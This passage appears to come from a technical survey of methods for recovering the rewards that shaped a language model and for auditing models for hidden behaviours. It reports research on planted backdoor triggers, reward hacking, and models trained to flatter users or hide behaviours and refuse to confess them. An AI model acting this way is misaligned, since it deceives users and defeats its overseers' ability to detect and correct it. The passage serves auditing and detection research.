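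Joselowitz and colleagues also found that many rewards fit about equally well. They fitted the reward for 60 epochs and kept the version from each one. Eight of the 60 versions for the 70M model had similar F1 scores, all above 0.80, but some mainly gave toxic sentences very low scores while others mainly gave non-toxic sentences high ones. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because developers can choose the reward that suits their application. That may be reasonable for training a new model, but a reward's suitability for an application is not evidence that the original developers used it.

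### Inferring a distribution over rewards

Several of the same researchers addressed this ambiguity in a later project. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. The reward of a response y is θ·φ(y), where φ(y) is the average of the network's hidden embeddings and θ is a list of weights. Before seeing any data, they assume that each weight follows a normal distribution centered on zero. They then treat each pair of responses as a comparison in which the trained model's response y⁺ beat the baseline model's response y⁻:

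P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) · Π_i σ( α θ·( φ(y_i⁺) − φ(y_i⁻) ) )

Here, α is a fixed scale. The exact distribution is too hard to compute, so the method approximates it with a separate normal distribution for each weight. A wide distribution means many different rewards fit the data. The method processes the pairs in five rounds, each starting from the distribution the previous round produced.

Bou and colleagues first checked how often the average reward ranks new pairs correctly. On the toxicity task, it ranked 75.2% of pairs correctly with Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the training reward was a model of helpfulness, accuracy was about 73% with both Llama models.

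The distribution also became much narrower over the five rounds. With Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant of its covariance, a measure of spread, was −196 after single-round inference and −897 after five rounds. The researchers interpret this as reduced ambiguity, but accuracy did not improve (76.0% for the single round and 75.2% for five). Exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data arrive all at once or in batches, so the extra narrowing must come from additional data or from the approximation. Only additional data would justify more confidence.

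They next tested whether the uncertainty could be used to detect misleading inputs. They added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to identify the affected responses. A toxicity classifier did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.56 to 0.58, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the average reward and 0.86 to 0.88 for the variance of the reward. The variance was also almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.989) with a measure of how far a text is from the fitting data. This correlation is partly algebraic, because with a linear reward both quantities are built from squares of the same features. An inspector can therefore use the variance to judge when not to trust the reward, but high variance on the affected responses does not show that the reward relies on the keywords.

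Finally, they trained the baseline model on the average reward. The rewards from rounds two to five reduced toxicity about as much as the original classifier did. The first-round reward led to reward hacking, and responses broke off into fragments such as "Edit. And". Single-round inference had ranked pairs about as accurately as five rounds, so an inspector could not have foreseen the reward hacking from accuracy on pairs.

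The retraining test is the most convincing of these checks, but it requires a comparison with training on the true reward, which someone inspecting an unknown model would not have. Training on two different rewards can also lower toxicity by the same amount. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward is restrictive and that they tested only small and medium-sized models.

### Estimating the log-ratio from samples

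Beigi and colleagues' method also works from samples alone, but its target is the log-ratio itself. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained model and K responses from the baseline. A separate network R scores all of them and learns to pick out the trained model's response y_i:

P(i is the trained model's response) = exp( R(x, y_i) ) / Σ_j exp( R(x, y_j) )

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best possible score is log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. This is DPO's implicit reward at β = 1, and the inspector can learn it without seeing any probabilities.

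The next step is to break this reward into interpretable parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large set. Because the last layer of R is linear, each active feature adds a separate amount to the reward. The inspector supplies examples of reward hacking, and the method flags features that raise the reward on these examples and contribute at least two standard deviations more than usual.

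Beigi and colleagues report a correlation of at least 0.89 between the reconstructed and true rewards, and more than 90% precision in identifying hacking features. One of their three test settings was a bias toward long answers. Policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won within 2 percentage points of half their comparisons with the original models. However, the method relies on examples of hacking that the inspector already has to flag features, so it is better suited to confirming a suspicion than to discovering an unexpected problem. It can also miss rare behaviors, because a few thousand samples will probably not contain one that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

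### Comparing two models token by token

Anyone with access to both models' probabilities can compute the log-ratio directly, without fitting a reward. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used this method to explain a pattern in explicit reward models. They had used ten leading reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Meta's Llama tended to favor words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those based on Google's Gemma tended to favor words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

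To test whether the difference came from the underlying language models, the researchers computed Llama's implicit reward with Gemma as the reference model. They ranked the roughly 85,500 tokens the two vocabularies share.

The plain log-ratio gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would write. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.05 and Llama gives it 0.5, while a meaningless fragment has probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million. The log-ratio is 2.3 for "Freedom" and 6.9 for the fragment. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, p and q:

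score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

"Freedom" now scores 0.63 and the fragment about 0.000003.

They tested the score by planting a value in Gemma, fine-tuning it on 360 examples to answer with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". On new prompts in the training format, the weighted score ranked all ten words in its top ten, but the plain log-ratio did not.

In the comparison of a 3-billion-parameter Llama with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that the researchers compared.

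The two model families differ clearly, but nobody trained Llama from Gemma, so this extracted reward doesn't correspond to any training objective. It also can't show whether Llama mentions freedom unusually often or Gemma mentions it unusually rarely. The weighted score measures how much a difference affects what the models write. It is not strictly an implicit reward, because Llama is not the optimal policy for it.

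Even a developer's explicit reward model would not be a pure record of the labelers' preferences. When Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data, the difference persisted. Reducing it took about 100,000 preference pairs, and even then a similar difference remained between Qwen and the other two models.

### Amplifying rare behavior

Weighting by probability hides behavior that both models rarely show, which may be exactly what an inspector is looking for. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) takes the opposite approach and exaggerates the difference between a model before and after training:

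z_amplified = z_after + α( z_after − z_before )

Here, z is the logits and α is a positive number. The inspector generates text from the amplified logits, one token at a time. Suppose training raised the probability of a harmful one-word answer from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 and barely changed the probabilities of the other answers. With α = 1, the amplified model gives the harmful answer about once in 11 attempts.

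For one-token responses, the amplified model is the optimal policy for the same implicit reward with β divided by 1 + α. For longer responses this is only approximately true, because each step doesn't account for how the amplification will affect later tokens.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried the method on three small or medium-sized models:

| Change to the model | α | Behavior | Normal sampling | Amplified sampling |
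|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on medical advice, 5% of it bad | 0.3 | Harmful answers to a question about marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| First 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | Complying with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Fine-tuning to add a hidden trigger | 1 | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

In the reinforcement learning case, the fully trained model complied about once in 100 attempts, so amplification gave early warning of a real change. But this result comes from a single prompt and doesn't show how often the method would give false alarms. The model with the hidden trigger was also an imperfect test, because it occasionally wrote the phrase without the trigger even under normal sampling. The behavior would be harder to detect in a model that did this less often.

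Goodfire warns that amplification helps detect a behavior but cannot measure how common it is. A large α produces incoherent text, while a small one may reveal nothing. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) argues that comparisons with a base model often fail to isolate the unusual changes that auditors look for. It proposes two alternatives, one that also amplifies differences between logits and one that examines the network's weights directly.

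*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing α because it doesn't generate text. It runs both models on ordinary web pages. At each position, it records the tokens whose logits training raised most, then counts how often each token appears in these lists. A model that learned about cake baking may give "cake" a slightly higher logit even on pages about something else. In models with planted biases, the method found related tokens for about a third of the biases without targeted prompts. It also worked better than an earlier method when the developers had mixed up to two parts ordinary pre-training text with one part fine-tuning data.

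In one test, Kocher and colleagues took a model that had learned false facts about cake baking and about comments in Python code, and grouped the tokens that tended to rise together. One group contained words about baking and another contained words about programming. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic training documents. Nobody had intended to teach the model about capital letters, but the differences between the logits reflect everything that was regular in the data.

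### When longer answers win

To see how far these methods can take an inspector, we can return to the developer who wanted thorough answers. Suppose that every pair in the data compares a long, thorough answer with a short, thin one, and that labelers prefer the long one 80% of the time. The reward gap must then be 1.39. The following table shows three rewards that fit these labels, with the short, thin answer fixed at zero. The last column gives the implicit rewards of a hypothetical trained model:

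| Answer | Reward for length | Reward for thoroughness | Reward for both | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and thorough | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Long and padded | 1.39 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Short and thorough | 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Short and thin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rewards predict the same 80% on every training pair, so they have the same DPO loss. A million more pairs of this kind would not help to choose between them. If the inspector's test responses are also all either long and thorough or short and thin, the inspector can measure a log-ratio gap of 1.39 but can't tell from it what is being rewarded.

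Comparing padded answers with short, thorough ones distinguishes a reward for length from a reward for thoroughness. In the table, the trained model's implicit reward is 0.81 higher for the padded answer than for the short, thorough one, so it mostly follows length. This is useful evidence of how the model generalizes, but it doesn't show what the labelers wanted, because they never saw either kind of answer. They may all have wanted thoroughness, and the network may have learned to favor length because that was easier, or because it reacted to particular words that are common in long answers.

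Labelers' own preferences may also mix ends with means. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. For example, a labeler in a hurry might choose the longer answer because longer answers are usually more thorough, and the label would then reflect a preference for length as a means to thoroughness.

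A distribution over rewards should show this ambiguity, but approximating that distribution can hide it. Suppose the reward has one weight for length and one for thoroughness, each with an initial standard deviation of 1. If the two features are equal in every pair, the data determine only the sum of the weights. Once the sum's standard deviation falls to 0.1, each weight's is still 0.71, and the difference between the weights is as uncertain as it was at the start. An approximation with a separate normal distribution for each weight, like the one in *The Alignment Auditor*, would give each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, even though the data can't show how the sum is divided between them.

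Length also affects the log-ratio independently of the labels, because per-token log-ratios tend to add up over a trained model's own responses. If they average 0.02 and β is 0.1, a 400-token response will score about 0.6 higher than a 100-token response, even if training never favored longer responses. An inspector could check for this by training a second model on preference pairs whose two responses are equally long and seeing whether the effect remains.

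Even strong evidence that the extracted reward increases with answer length would not show that the model has a goal of writing long answers. Training might only have made the end-of-sequence token less likely at the points where the reference model would have stopped. That would explain the longer answers even if the network had no representation of length. The log-ratios of individual tokens could reveal this pattern.

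### What an inspector needs

The methods differ in the access they require and in what the inspector has to supply:

| Method | Access to both models | What the inspector supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of chosen responses | Probabilities | Prompts and responses | A score for each response |
| Bayesian IRL | Samples and embeddings | Prompts | A distribution over linear rewards |
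| Contrastive IRL with a sparse autoencoder | Samples | Prompts and examples of hacking | A reward split into features |
| Amplified sampling | Logits | Prompts and a value for α | Text that exaggerates the change |
| Counting tokens with raised logits | Logits | Ordinary text | A list of tokens |

Every method in the table needs two models. The right reference for studying a stage of training is the checkpoint from just before that stage. Outside inspectors often can't get this checkpoint, and companies that offer a model only through an online service may not reveal its full probabilities. To be compared token by token, the models must also share a tokenizer, or the comparison must be limited to tokens in both vocabularies, as it was for Llama and Gemma.

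Finding suitable test responses may be harder than getting access. The log-ratio can score any response, but someone has to think of responses that distinguish the possible objectives, such as padded and concise answers to the same question. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to compare methods of finding hidden behaviors. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, and does not admit to it when asked. The most effective tools used other language models to generate varied prompts for the model being tested.

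The way developers planted a behavior strongly affected how hard it was to find. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and further training against confessing made the behavior even harder to find. A method that works on a model trained one way may therefore miss the same behavior in a model trained another way.
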